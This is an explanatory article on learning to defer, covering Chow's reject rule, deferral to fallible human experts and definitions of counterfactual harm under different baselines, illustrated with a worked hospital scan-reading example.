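# Learning to defer to a human: when deferral reduces counterfactual harm and which guarantees hold

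## Classifiers that can hand a case to a human

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning about dividing decisions between a model and a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defines a learning-to-defer system as one that either makes an automated prediction or delegates the decision to a human expert. Online platforms moderate content in roughly this way. An algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate, and a team of moderators screens the rest.

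That example comes from *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), which also describes the parts clearly. The classifier is a model that predicts a label for each case from the data on file. The human can label the same cases and may know things about them that are not on file. The deferral rule, which papers often call the rejector or the triage policy, takes the data on a case and returns either "automate" or "defer". Only the classifier decides an automated case and only the human decides a deferred one, so the system's error on any case is the error of whichever decided it. This differs from decision support, where a judge or a doctor reads the model's output on every case and then decides.

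### What a threshold on confidence does

Most classifiers produce a probability for each possible label. The usual measure of confidence is the largest of these probabilities, as in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). The simplest deferral rule defers every case where this number is below a fixed threshold. For a yes-or-no question and a threshold of 0.8, the system answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and defers otherwise.

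Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, and a classifier gives each one a yes-or-no reading with one of three levels of confidence. It assigns 0.96 to the 500 scans in group A, 0.85 to the 300 in group B and 0.60 to the 200 in group C. Later checks of every scan show that it was right on 480 in group A, 255 in group B and 120 in group C, or 96%, 85% and 60%. The classifier is calibrated, which means that among cases given the same confidence, the share it gets right equals that confidence. It can still be wrong on any particular scan, and its confidence of 0.96 doesn't show which 20 scans in group A it misread.

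With a threshold of 0.5, the hospital defers nothing, and the classifier gets 855 of the 1,000 scans right. Raising the threshold to 0.7 defers group C. The deferral rate, or share of cases handed to the human, is then 20%, and the classifier gets 735 of the remaining 800 scans right, or 91.9%. Raising it to 0.9 also defers group B, which brings the deferral rate to 50% and accuracy on the automated scans to 96%. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), describes this trade-off as the central one. Answering fewer cases reduces the model's mistakes, but a model that answers almost none is useless, even if it is accurate.

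The survey also separates two reasons for distrusting a prediction. A case may be ambiguous, because the available data do not determine the label or because the model is too simple to capture the pattern. Or it may be novel, unlike anything in the training data, as when a sensor breaks. A confidence threshold works well only for ambiguous cases. Many common classifiers learn only the boundary between labels and do not measure how unusual an input is, so they can assign high confidence to a kind of scan that was absent from the training data. Detecting such scans requires a separate check on the input.

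### Chow's reject option

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the threshold rule in a 1957 paper for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Worn print and noisy equipment made some characters ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject a character and leave it for a rescan or manual inspection. He returned to the rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

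The rule follows from comparing costs. Let $W_c$, $W_r$ and $W_e$ be the costs of a correct reading, a reject and an error, in rising order. A reject costs $W_r$ for certain. An answer that is right with probability $p$ costs $pW_c + (1-p)W_e$ on average. Rejecting is the cheaper choice when

$$1 - p > t, \qquad t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}.$$

If a correct reading has a loss of 0 and an error has a loss of 1, then $t$ is the loss from a reject. A hospital that regards a reject as one fifth as bad as an error sets $t = 0.2$ and accepts only readings with confidence of at least 0.8. In the example, it rejects group C, for a total loss of 200 × 0.2 = 40, which is less than the loss of 80 from the errors the classifier would have made there.

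Chow concluded from this that $t$ is also a ceiling on the error rate, since every accepted case has an error probability of at most $t$. Chow also concluded that rejection always avoids fewer errors than the number of cases rejected, since some of the rejected answers would have been correct. Rejecting group C, for example, removes 80 errors but also discards 120 correct readings.

The 1970 paper also shows that, if the probabilities are correct, one can calculate the error rate from the reject rates at different thresholds, without checking any answers. For the 1,000 scans, this gives 0.04 × 500 + 0.15 × 300 + 0.40 × 200 = 145 errors, which agrees with the 855 correct readings. Chow valued this because finding errors usually takes human inspection, and counting rejects does not.

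All of this depends on the probabilities being accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejects when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a different threshold for each class. The probabilities don't have to be exact, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule uses only the side of the threshold on which a case falls. With the threshold at 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Errors do damage when they move cases across the threshold. If the classifier reported 0.85 for the scans in group C, a threshold of 0.8 would automate all 200 of them, and 80 would be wrong.

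### From a fixed cost to a fallible human

Chow's formula assigns the same penalty to every reject. That is reasonable when a reject leads to a further medical test or transfers a caller to a customer representative, two examples from *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016). It is much less reasonable when a reject leads to a person who must make the same decision and whose accuracy varies from case to case.

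Suppose the human in the hospital were right on only half of group C. Chow's rule would still reject the whole group, because the rule doesn't depend on the human's accuracy. The system would get 735 + 100 = 835 scans right, fewer than the 855 the classifier gets right alone.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) fixed this problem in *Predict Responsibly*, which also named learning to defer. They replaced the fixed penalty for rejecting a case with the loss the human incurs on it, plus an optional small penalty for the human's time. They also proved that the older method is a special case of theirs. If the human's loss is the same on every case, the two training objectives coincide once the penalty per deferral is adjusted by that constant. Their example is a melanoma classifier that performs badly on the non-pigmented form of the disease. Chow's rule would hand those patients to the doctor,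 but if the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the classifier should decide despite its low confidence.

The formulation has lasted. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, start from nearly the same expression,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r)\cdot \text{classifier's loss} + r \cdot \text{expert's loss}\big] + c\cdot P(r=1),$$

where $r$ is 1 for a deferred case and 0 for an automated one, and $c$ is the charge for each deferral. Deleting the expert's loss gives back Chow's problem. The "expert" need not be a person either; engineers use the same scheme to send difficult inputs from a small model to a larger one.

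Madras and colleagues tested the idea on two real datasets, one on whether criminal defendants reoffend and one on patients' burden of disease. They had no record of human decisions, so they simulated the human with a second neural network that received one extra piece of information. In one experiment they made the simulated human unreliable on one subgroup (younger defendants, or male patients) by flipping its answers there with 30% probability. This made it less accurate overall than the classifier, but combining the two still gave better results than using either alone. The learned rule deferred more cases from the subgroup where the simulated human was reliable. A confidence threshold could not have done this, because the classifier can be equally confident about cases from different subgroups.

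The test was relatively easy. The simulated human's errors depended on age or sex, which were among the classifier's inputs, so the deferral rule could detect the pattern. Real people's mistakes may not correlate with any recorded feature.

### Four joint outcomes

To work out what the human adds, the hospital's records must also include the human's answer for each scan. Suppose the human has read all 1,000 scans without seeing the classifier's answers. Each scan then has one of four outcomes: both are right, only the classifier is right, only the human is right, or neither is.

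| Group | Confidence | Scans | Both right | Classifier only | Human only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 500 | 435 | 45 | 15 | 5 |
| B | 0.85 | 300 | 210 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| C | 0.60 | 200 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| All | | 1,000 | 745 | 110 | 95 | 50 |

For a given kind of case, the classifier is right with probability $m$ and the human with probability $h$. In group A, $m$ is 480/500 = 0.96 and $h$ is 450/500 = 0.90. In group B, they are 0.85 and 0.80. In group C, the human is more accurate, with $m$ at 0.60 and $h$ at 0.75. The difference $m - h$ equals the rate at which only the classifier is right minus the rate at which only the human is right, because the scans that both read correctly cancel out. For group A, that is 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06.

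Overall the classifier is right on 855 scans and the human on 840. An administrator choosing between them would take the classifier, by a small margin. Splitting the work does better than either:

| Deferred | Deferral rate | Right among automated | Right among deferred | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 855 of 1,000 | – | 855 |
| C | 20% | 735 of 800 | 150 of 200 | 885 |
| B and C | 50% | 480 of 500 | 390 of 500 | 870 |
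| Everything | 100% | – | 840 of 1,000 | 840 |

Deferring group C gains 30 correct readings, because it is the only group where the human is more likely to be right. Deferring group B as well loses 15 of those, even though accuracy on the automated scans rises to 96%. A hospital that tracked only accuracy on the automated scans would therefore defer too much. No threshold here produces more than 885 correct readings. A rule that always chose whichever of the classifier and the human was right would produce 950, but all scans within a group have the same confidence, so a threshold cannot separate them.

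Real readers show a similar pattern. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) studied photographs of the back of the eye that doctors had graded for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by high blood sugar. The doctors' error rate was roughly 5.5%. Giving every photograph to the algorithm lowered it to 4%, and the best division of photographs between the doctors and the algorithm lowered it to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on around 40% of the photographs and far more than usual on a small set. The 3.5% figure also includes the benefit of extra opinions, because the calculation assumes that doctors use the time saved by automating easy photographs to give more opinions on the hard ones.

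### What accuracy leaves open

A recent screening trial shows why a better total does not rule out harm to individual patients. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared standard double reading of mammograms with a strategy in which no radiologist read the examinations that AI classed as low risk. The study covered 31,301 women, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. An abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer (2026) reports that the AI strategy cut workload by 63.6% and raised detected cancers from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. The recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, also rose by 14.8% and did not meet the trial's criterion for being no worse than under standard reading. The AI strategy could have produced the net gain of one cancer per 1,000 while missing some cancers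 that double reading would have found, if it found a larger number that double reading would have missed.

With group C deferred, the system reads 45 more of the 1,000 scans correctly than the human would alone. This is a net gain: in groups A and B, the classifier correctly reads 90 scans that the human would have got wrong, but misreads 45 that the human would have got right. The accuracies $m$ and $h$ don't determine the size of that loss. With both unchanged in every group, the number of scans in groups A and B that only the human reads correctly could be anything from 0 to 65, and the system would still read 885 scans correctly in total.

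For those 45 patients, the new system replaced a correct reading with a wrong one. If the alternative was for the human to read every scan, each of them suffered counterfactual harm, meaning a worse outcome than under a stated alternative. The change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the number of patients who gained (90) and the number who lost (45), so it doesn't show who was made worse off or relative to which alternative.

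## Choosing the baseline against which harm is counted

Those 45 patients count as harmed only if the baseline is the human reading every scan. If the hospital would otherwise have run the classifier alone, the new system made no difference to them, because the classifier would have misread their scans anyway. So someone has to choose the baseline before counting harm.

### The counterfactual comparative account

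Under the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy, an action harms a person who would have been better off, on balance, without it, and benefits a person who would have been worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this definition into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. Because "without it" can mean several things, they compare the action with a chosen baseline, which they call the default action. For a new drug the default might be a placebo, and for a negligent medical decision it might be standard care.

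Write $a$ for the action, $\bar a$ for the default action, $x$ for the facts of the case, $y$ for the outcome and $U$ for its value to the person. Let $Y_{\bar a}$ be the outcome the default action would have produced. Then

$$\text{harm}(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

The sum runs over every outcome $y^*$ that might have followed the default action, weighted by its probability given what actually happened. An outcome adds to the harm only if it is better than the actual one, and it adds the size of the difference. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. Since $\max\{0,d\}-\max\{0,-d\}=d$ for any number $d$, the averages satisfy

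$$\text{average benefit}-\text{average harm}=\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,x]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \bar a,x].$$

Two actions can have the same average utility but very different amounts of harm. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% with either treatment, but they say doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. If the default action is no treatment, treatment 1 has zero harm, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated. Its larger benefit, 0.4 compared with 0.3 for treatment 1, offsets this harm.

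The figure of 0.1 assumes that a patient's allergy to treatment 2 is independent of whether they would recover untreated. The survival rates alone are consistent with any harm from 0, if treatment 2 killed only patients who would have died untreated, to 0.2, if it killed only patients who would have recovered.

To bring harm into a decision, Richens and colleagues replace utility with

$$V=U-\lambda\cdot\text{harm},$$

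where $\lambda$ is the harm aversion. At $\lambda=0$ only utility counts. Because utility already includes harm once, a positive $\lambda$ makes a unit of harm weigh $1+\lambda$ times as much as a unit of benefit. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores $0.8-0.1\lambda$, so any positive $\lambda$ favours treatment 1.

Avoiding harm can require only a small loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied a harm-averse objective to a dose-response model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, with a zero dose as the default. Giving up 2% of the drug's effect on symptoms reduced expected harm by 90%. However, this harm was calculated from the model, because no trial can observe one patient on two doses at the same time.

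Harm aversion also differs from risk aversion. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice. It can scale her stake up or down, cancel the investment, or add a guaranteed $10 to the return. An assistant that penalises variance never picks the guaranteed $10, however large the penalty, because it treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. One that penalises harm relative to Alice's original investment picks it once $\lambda$ is high enough. Chow's reject rule is somewhat like the variance penalty, since it rejects every scan on which the classifier is unsure. If a scan is so ambiguous that the human would misread it too, automating it does no harm relative to the human.

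### Starting from the human's own decision

Richens and colleagues start with an action someone has taken and ask what the default would have produced. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) reverse this comparison for a system that gives an expert a shortlist of labels to choose from. They start with a decision the expert made alone and ask whether the same expert would have made a mistake using the system.

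Let $R_{\text{alone}}$ be 1 if the human alone is right and 0 otherwise, and let $R_{\text{system}}$ be the same for the decision made with the system. Richens's version takes $R_{\text{system}}$ as known and averages over the possible values of $R_{\text{alone}}$. Straitouri's version does the reverse. Averaging over all cases then removes the difference, since both become

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\,R_{\text{alone}}-R_{\text{system}}\}\big]=P(R_{\text{alone}}=1,\;R_{\text{system}}=0).$$

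The two versions need different data, however. As Straitouri and colleagues point out, Richens's version requires records of people using the system, so the hospital would have to deploy it, and perhaps cause harm, to measure the harm. Straitouri's version can use records of people working alone and an assumption about how a shortlist changes their answers.

Deferral is simpler than a shortlist in this respect. A hospital can run the classifier on old scans without anyone acting on the output, and compare its answers with the human's. The hospital in the example got its figure of 45 this way. Once the system is live and defers only group C, no human reads the 800 automated scans. Later checks would still reveal the classifier's 65 errors among them, but not which 45 the human would have avoided.

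### Deferral under two baselines

In deferral, the action is the choice of who decides a case. Let $U$ be 1 for a correct reading and 0 for a wrong one, and take the human deciding every case alone as the baseline. A deferred case cannot come out worse, because the human decides it either way. An automated case comes out worse when the human would have been right and the classifier is wrong. Write $q_{\text{human}}(x)$ for the human-only-right rate on cases of kind $x$, $q_{\text{classifier}}(x)$ for the classifier-only-right rate, and $r(x)=1$ if the rule defers. The definition then gives

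$$\text{harm}=\mathbb{E}[(1-r)\,q_{\text{human}}],\qquad \text{benefit}=\mathbb{E}[(1-r)\,q_{\text{classifier}}].$$

Deferring another kind of case removes a non-negative term from the sum that defines the harm. More deferral can therefore reduce the harm but never increase it, and deferring everything reduces it to zero.

All of this holds even if the human is inaccurate, provided they decide deferred cases exactly as they would alone. If the hospital's reader were right only half the time, deferring every scan would still cause no harm, because patients would be no worse off than with the reader alone. But if readers grow tired from seeing only difficult scans, or guess more because they know the classifier was unsure, deferred cases can come out worse too.

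With the classifier alone as the baseline, everything reverses. An automated case can't change, and a deferred one comes out worse when only the classifier would have been right:

$$\text{harm}=\mathbb{E}[r\,q_{\text{classifier}}],\qquad \text{benefit}=\mathbb{E}[r\,q_{\text{human}}].$$

Each further deferral can now only add harm, and the option with no harm is to defer nothing. For the 1,000 scans, the counts are:

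| Deferred | Harm, against human | Benefit, against human | Net | Harm, against classifier | Benefit, against classifier | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 | 110 | +15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 45 | 90 | +45 | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| B and C | 15 | 45 | +30 | 65 | 80 | +15 |
| Everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 110 | 95 | −15 |

With the human as the baseline, the harm rate falls from 9.5% when everything is automated to 4.5% when the hospital defers C and 1.5% when it defers B and C. With the classifier as the baseline, the harm rate for the same three policies rises from zero to 2% and then 6.5%. The net columns show the change in accuracy relative to the human's 840 correct readings and the classifier's 855.

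The two net columns differ by 15 in every row, so the four options rank the same in both, and a hospital with a harm aversion of zero doesn't need to choose a baseline. The choice matters once harm gets extra weight. With $\lambda=1$, the hospital subtracts the harm from the net figure a second time. Against the human, deferring C then scores 45 − 45 = 0, and deferring B and C scores 30 − 15 = 15, the best of the four. Against the classifier, deferring C scores 30 − 20 = 10, the best of the four, and deferring B and C scores 15 − 65 = −50. The hospital would therefore defer 500 scans if it measured harm against the human and 200 if it measured harm against the classifier.

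An obvious baseline is whatever would be in place without the change. In the mammography trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues, that was standard double reading. If a hospital already defers group C and is considering deferring B as well, its current rule is a reasonable baseline, and the change would harm 45 patients and help 30. This comparison leaves out any harm the current rule already causes, so it is narrower than a comparison with the human alone.

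### The denominator and the other half of the requirement

So far the harm rate has been a share of all cases. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) based its framework on two principles, avoiding counterfactual harm and enabling complementarity. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, restate these principles as limits on two conditional rates. The human proposes a set of possible answers and the AI refines it. If the human's set contains the true answer, the final set may lose it with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If the human's set misses the true answer, the final set must recover it with probability at least $1-\delta$.

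The harm rate here is a share of the cases the human had right. When the hospital defers C, the rate is 45 of 840, or 5.4%, instead of 4.5% of all scans. A 5% limit would therefore forbid the rule under this convention but allow it if harm were counted as a share of all scans. The complementarity rate is 90 of the 160 scans the human misreads, or 56%. Full deferral scores zero on both rates, so it satisfies a limit on harm but fails any requirement for complementarity.

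Noorani and colleagues also show how the human's own judgment can become an unclear baseline. In a conversation of several rounds, people revise their answers in response to the AI, so it is no longer obvious what they would have decided without it. The user of the framework has to choose whether leaving out the truth counts as harm only when the human's latest set contains it, when the last two sets do, or when any set so far has. If a doctor has the right diagnosis in the first round and drops it in the second, and the AI then leaves it out, the omission is harm under the last rule but not the first. In this multi-round version, Noorani and colleagues divide by the number of all problems, including those where the human did not have the answer, so the same research group uses both denominators.

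### Disputes over the default

Richens and colleagues treat the default action as part of the question being asked, not as something the formula supplies. Choosing it often involves a judgment about duties. If clinical guidelines require treatment 1, that treatment is the natural default, and a doctor who withholds it can harm the patient. For a passing bystander with no duty of care, the natural default is doing nothing, so a bystander who does nothing has failed to help but has not caused harm.

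*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility instead of a default action. Under its definition, an action harms someone if the outcome is worse than this default and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. The paper applies this to a system that reads brain scans more accurately than people do overall, but misses an operable tumour in a patient who then dies. The family and the hospital agree that the patient would probably have lived if a human had made the diagnosis, and the family counts this as harm. The hospital could answer that using the system is the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. The paper treats this as a disagreement about the default, which its definition can express but not settle. Measuring harm against the outcome if the human had decided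 alone means adopting the family's default.

In another of their examples, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car, but its built-in standard allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take control. So it steers into the safety fence without alerting Bob, who is injured. The manufacturer recognises two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing, and doing nothing would have been worse. Bob adds a third, warning him, and claims that he could then have avoided both collisions. They disagree about whether the human's decision belongs among the alternatives and how good it would have been. A deferral system's records can help with the second question only if they include human decisions on similar cases.

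*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) returns to the two treatments but compares each with every alternative. It puts the harm at 16% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 2. All 20% of patients who die after treatment 2 count as harmed, because it killed them before the disease could. Treatment 1 also leaves 20% dead, and four fifths of them would have survived under treatment 2, which gives 16%.

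They also object that when no treatment is the default, leaving patients untreated counts as zero harm, so a doctor who minimised harm would treat nobody rather than give treatment 2. Full deferral has zero harm for the same reason. The objection is a good reason not to minimise harm alone, but it is weaker against the objective $U-\lambda\cdot\text{harm}$, under which no treatment scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores $0.8-0.1\lambda$. Leaving patients untreated then scores higher only if $\lambda$ is above 3.

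Richens and colleagues reply that the default action's zero harm is trivial, because any action does no harm compared with itself, and that it doesn't make the default the right action. They add that comparing treatment 1 with every alternative makes it look harmful even when it leaves no patient worse off than no treatment would. In their view, a patient who would have done better on treatment 2 has received a smaller benefit rather than a harm.

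Comparing with every alternative would also make a separate count of harm redundant for the hospital. Suppose the default utility is that of a correct reading, and a misreading is harm whenever the other decider would have been right. Deferring C then harms 65 patients, 45 with automated scans and 20 with deferred ones. This equals the gap between the 885 correct readings under this rule and the 950 that a perfect choice of decider would achieve. The same holds for every deferral rule, so the least harmful rule is simply the most accurate one. Counting the scans that both would misread, as Beckers and colleagues count every death after treatment 2, adds 50 to each option and does not change the ranking. With a fixed baseline, the hospital can instead give special protection to patients whose scans the existing reader would have read correctly.

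Their warning about totals applies under any baseline. Few people would regard two policies as equal if both harm the same number of people, but one does so at random and the other mostly within an identifiable group. When the hospital defers group C, the overall harm rate is 4.5%, but the rate is 3% in group A, 10% in group B and zero in group C. They suggest adding a penalty when the average harm in a group specified in advance exceeds the population's average by more than a set margin.

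### Three treatments and a circular ranking

Statisticians such as Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn would avoid comparing individual outcomes. They defend the standard rule in medicine of treating when treatment raises the average recovery rate. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want harm to weigh more than benefit. Beckers and colleagues read their position as a rule to treat only when the probability of benefit exceeds $1+\lambda$ times the probability of harm, where $\lambda$ is the extra weight given to harm. The two rules are the same when $\lambda=0$.

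Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, argue that counting harm can also produce inconsistent choices. They imagine three options for tuberculosis, with six outcomes ranked from 1 (worst) to 6 (best):

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1), for 1/6 of patients | Latent tuberculosis (4), for 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), for 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5), for 1/2 |
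| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), for 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6), for 1/6 |

Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, between 1/2 and 2/3 would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and between 2/3 and 5/6 would do better untreated than on weak antibiotics. The exact shares are unknown because a trial measures how often each outcome occurs under each option, but not how the same patient would do under two different options. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

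Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities. Each option then has a single number, so the comparisons cannot form a circle. If the ranks serve as utilities, all three options score 3.5. However, someone must choose the utilities, and Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that different choices that respect the ranking of outcomes can put the three options in any order.

They trace the problem to counting patients without regard to the size of the change. A patient who avoids death counts the same as one who avoids nausea. The formula of Richens and colleagues does include size, and this is enough to break the circle. Suppose a switch from option 1 to option 2 is acceptable when it raises expected utility by more than $\lambda H_{12}$, where $H_{12}$ is the average harm of option 2 with option 1 as the baseline and $\lambda$ is at least zero. Any patient's loss in going from option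 1 to option 3 is at most the loss from 1 to 2 plus the loss from 2 to 3. If both of those switches are acceptable, then

$$\mathbb{E}[U_3]-\mathbb{E}[U_1]>\lambda(H_{12}+H_{23})\ge\lambda H_{13},$$

so the direct switch is acceptable as well. And since every acceptable switch raises expected utility, no sequence of them can return to its starting point.

Koch and Imai (2025) give a more general reply in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*. They cite a companion paper showing that preferences based on counterfactual losses are coherent and satisfy a generalised form of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under risk. Their own result is that if each person reveals the outcome of only one option, even an ideal experiment can identify the average loss only when the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's outcome. Harm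 does not have this form, because it depends on the human being right and the classifier being wrong on the same case. They also prove that with two options, every loss of this form ranks policies exactly as some ordinary loss does, so restricting the loss to such sums would not help a hospital with two deciders either.

When the outcome is whether a scan is read correctly, the hospital can observe it for both the human and the classifier, since both can read the same scan. But when the outcome is the patient's survival, the hospital can observe it for only one of them, because each patient receives only the treatment that followed from one reading.

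For deferral, the circular ranking needs at least three possible deciders and outcomes with more than two grades. Sawant and Stensrud note that it does not arise when outcomes are binary, so it cannot occur in a hospital with one classifier, one human and readings that are either right or wrong. It could occur in a hospital that could also send scans to a second radiologist and that graded results by how late it found a cancer, if the hospital counted harmed patients without weighing their losses and reset the baseline to its latest arrangement after every change. Keeping a single baseline prevents the circle, but the order still depends on which baseline is chosen. Weak antibiotics harm more patients than strong ones when the baseline is no treatment. If the baseline is strong antibiotics, giving no treatment harms the most patients, except in the boundary case where it ties with weak antibiotics.

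## Checking the conditions under which deferral helps

Deferring a case can never add harm when the baseline is the human's decision, and it can never remove harm when the baseline is the classifier's. Neither baseline therefore shows which of the two should decide a particular case. A stricter baseline, the better of the two deciders on each case, does show this, because an error then counts as harm whenever the other decider would have been right.

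### Why the more accurate decider causes less harm

Take all cases of one kind, such as the scans in group C. Automating them causes harm at the human-only-right rate, and deferring them causes harm at the classifier-only-right rate. Each rate is that decider's accuracy minus the share of cases that both get right, so

$$q_{\text{human}}-q_{\text{classifier}}=\big(h-P(\text{both right})\big)-\big(m-P(\text{both right})\big)=h-m.$$

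The left-hand side is the harm that deferral removes minus the harm that it adds. Deferring therefore lowers expected harm exactly when $h$ exceeds $m$ on that kind of case, provided the human is as accurate on deferred cases as they would be alone. For the hospital's three groups, the numbers of patients harmed are:

| Group | $m$ | $h$ | Harmed if automated | Harmed if deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
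| A | 0.96 | 0.90 | 15 | 45 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 30 | 45 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.75 | 50 | 20 |

The smaller figures in each row add up to the 65 patients harmed when the hospital defers only group C.

The two accuracies are enough to choose the decider, but they don't fix the amount of harm. Scans that only the human reads correctly are among those the human gets right and also among those the classifier gets wrong, so

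$$\max\{0,\,h-m\}\;\le\; q_{\text{human}}\;\le\;\min\{h,\,1-m\}.$$

In group C, automation could harm 30 to 80 patients and deferral 0 to 50. Whatever the true numbers are, automation harms 30 more patients than deferral.

The human and the classifier tend to misread the same scans. Both are wrong on 50, compared with the 31 expected if their errors were independent within each group. Assuming independence would therefore give 84 harmed patients instead of 65.

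### Average accuracy is the wrong test

A hospital that went by the classifier's small overall lead would automate everything and harm 95 patients, 30 more than necessary. The lead hides the group where the human is better:

$$0.5\times 0.06+0.3\times 0.05-0.2\times 0.15=0.015.$$

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) makes the same point, citing work that attributes the gains from collaboration mainly to differences in information, capabilities and error structure, rather than to overall accuracy alone.

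Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved a general version. If a classifier has a higher expected loss than the human on some set of cases that occurs with positive probability, then some deferral rule has a lower expected loss than full automation. A rule that defers exactly those cases is enough, however much better the classifier is on the rest.

They also worked out the best rule for a fixed classifier when the human can take at most a share $b$ of the cases. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the classifier's expected loss on a case minus the human's. If a loss is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $\Delta(x)=h(x)-m(x)$. The best rule defers when $\Delta(x)>t$, where

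$$t=\arg\min_{\tau\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\tau b+\max\{\Delta(x)-\tau,\,0\}\big].$$

The threshold $t$ is zero unless deferrals are capped. If they are, $t$ rises until the deferred cases fit within the cap, so the human gets the cases where deferring helps most. These may not be the ones where the classifier is least confident.

The cap is a maximum, so the rule can defer fewer scans than it allows. If the hospital's reader had time for 500 scans, the rule would still send only the 200 in group C, because $t$ can't go below zero and the gap is negative in groups A and B. If the reader had time for only 100, $t$ would be 0.15. Every scan in group C has that same gap, so the rule would defer nothing, because its inequality is strict. The hospital would have to break the tie, for example by picking 100 of the 200 scans at random, and would gain 15 correct readings instead of 30.

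The choice of whose accuracy $h$ measures matters a good deal in practice. Okati and colleagues let the human's answer vary, because different experts disagree about the same case. They show that replacing these answers with a single average prediction gives a biased estimate of the system's squared error. Measuring $h$ from majority votes can also mislead. Suppose three readers are each right on 80% of group B and make independent errors. Their majority vote is right on 89.6%, which beats the classifier's 85%. A hospital that measured $h$ this way would defer group B, then hand each scan to one reader who is right 80% of the time, losing 15 correct readings relative to the classifier.

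### How much a wrong estimate costs

A real hospital has only estimates of $m$ and $h$. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, calculated what a mistaken rule costs. They studied cascades of a small model and a larger one, so their "human" is another model. The mathematics is the same. If each deferral costs $c$, the best rule defers when $h-m>c$, and any other rule has an excess loss of

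$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|h-m-c|\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{the rule disagrees with the best rule}\}\,\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A wrong estimate therefore does damage only when it changes a decision, and that damage equals the true gap, regardless of the size of the estimation error.

Suppose $c = 0$ and the hospital overestimates the human's accuracy in group B. An estimate of 0.84 instead of 0.80 doesn't change the decision. With an estimate of 0.87, the hospital defers the group and loses 0.05 × 300 = 15 correct readings. With an estimate of 0.99, it still loses only 15. If the estimated accuracy gap between the two deciders is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, the excess loss is at most $\varepsilon$, because the rule can go wrong only on cases whose true gap is that small.

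Sometimes the hospital can rank cases correctly without estimating $h$ for each one. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a threshold on the classifier's accuracy, $m$, gives the best trade-off at every deferral rate when ranking cases by $m$ gives the same order as ranking them by $m-h$. The three groups meet this condition, since their values of $m$ are 0.96, 0.85 and 0.60 and their values of $m-h$ are 0.06, 0.05 and −0.15. A threshold on a calibrated classifier's confidence can therefore give the best policy, though the hospital still has to know something about $h$ to set the threshold correctly. The condition would fail if the human were right on only half of group C, because $m-h$ there would be 0.10, the highest of the three.

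The condition is easiest to satisfy when the human is equally accurate on every kind of case. A human whose errors are unrelated to the recorded data is equivalent for the deferral rule, which has only that data to work with. The rule can then use only confidence, and the threshold should equal the human's overall accuracy. In the hospital that would be 0.84, just low enough to automate group B.

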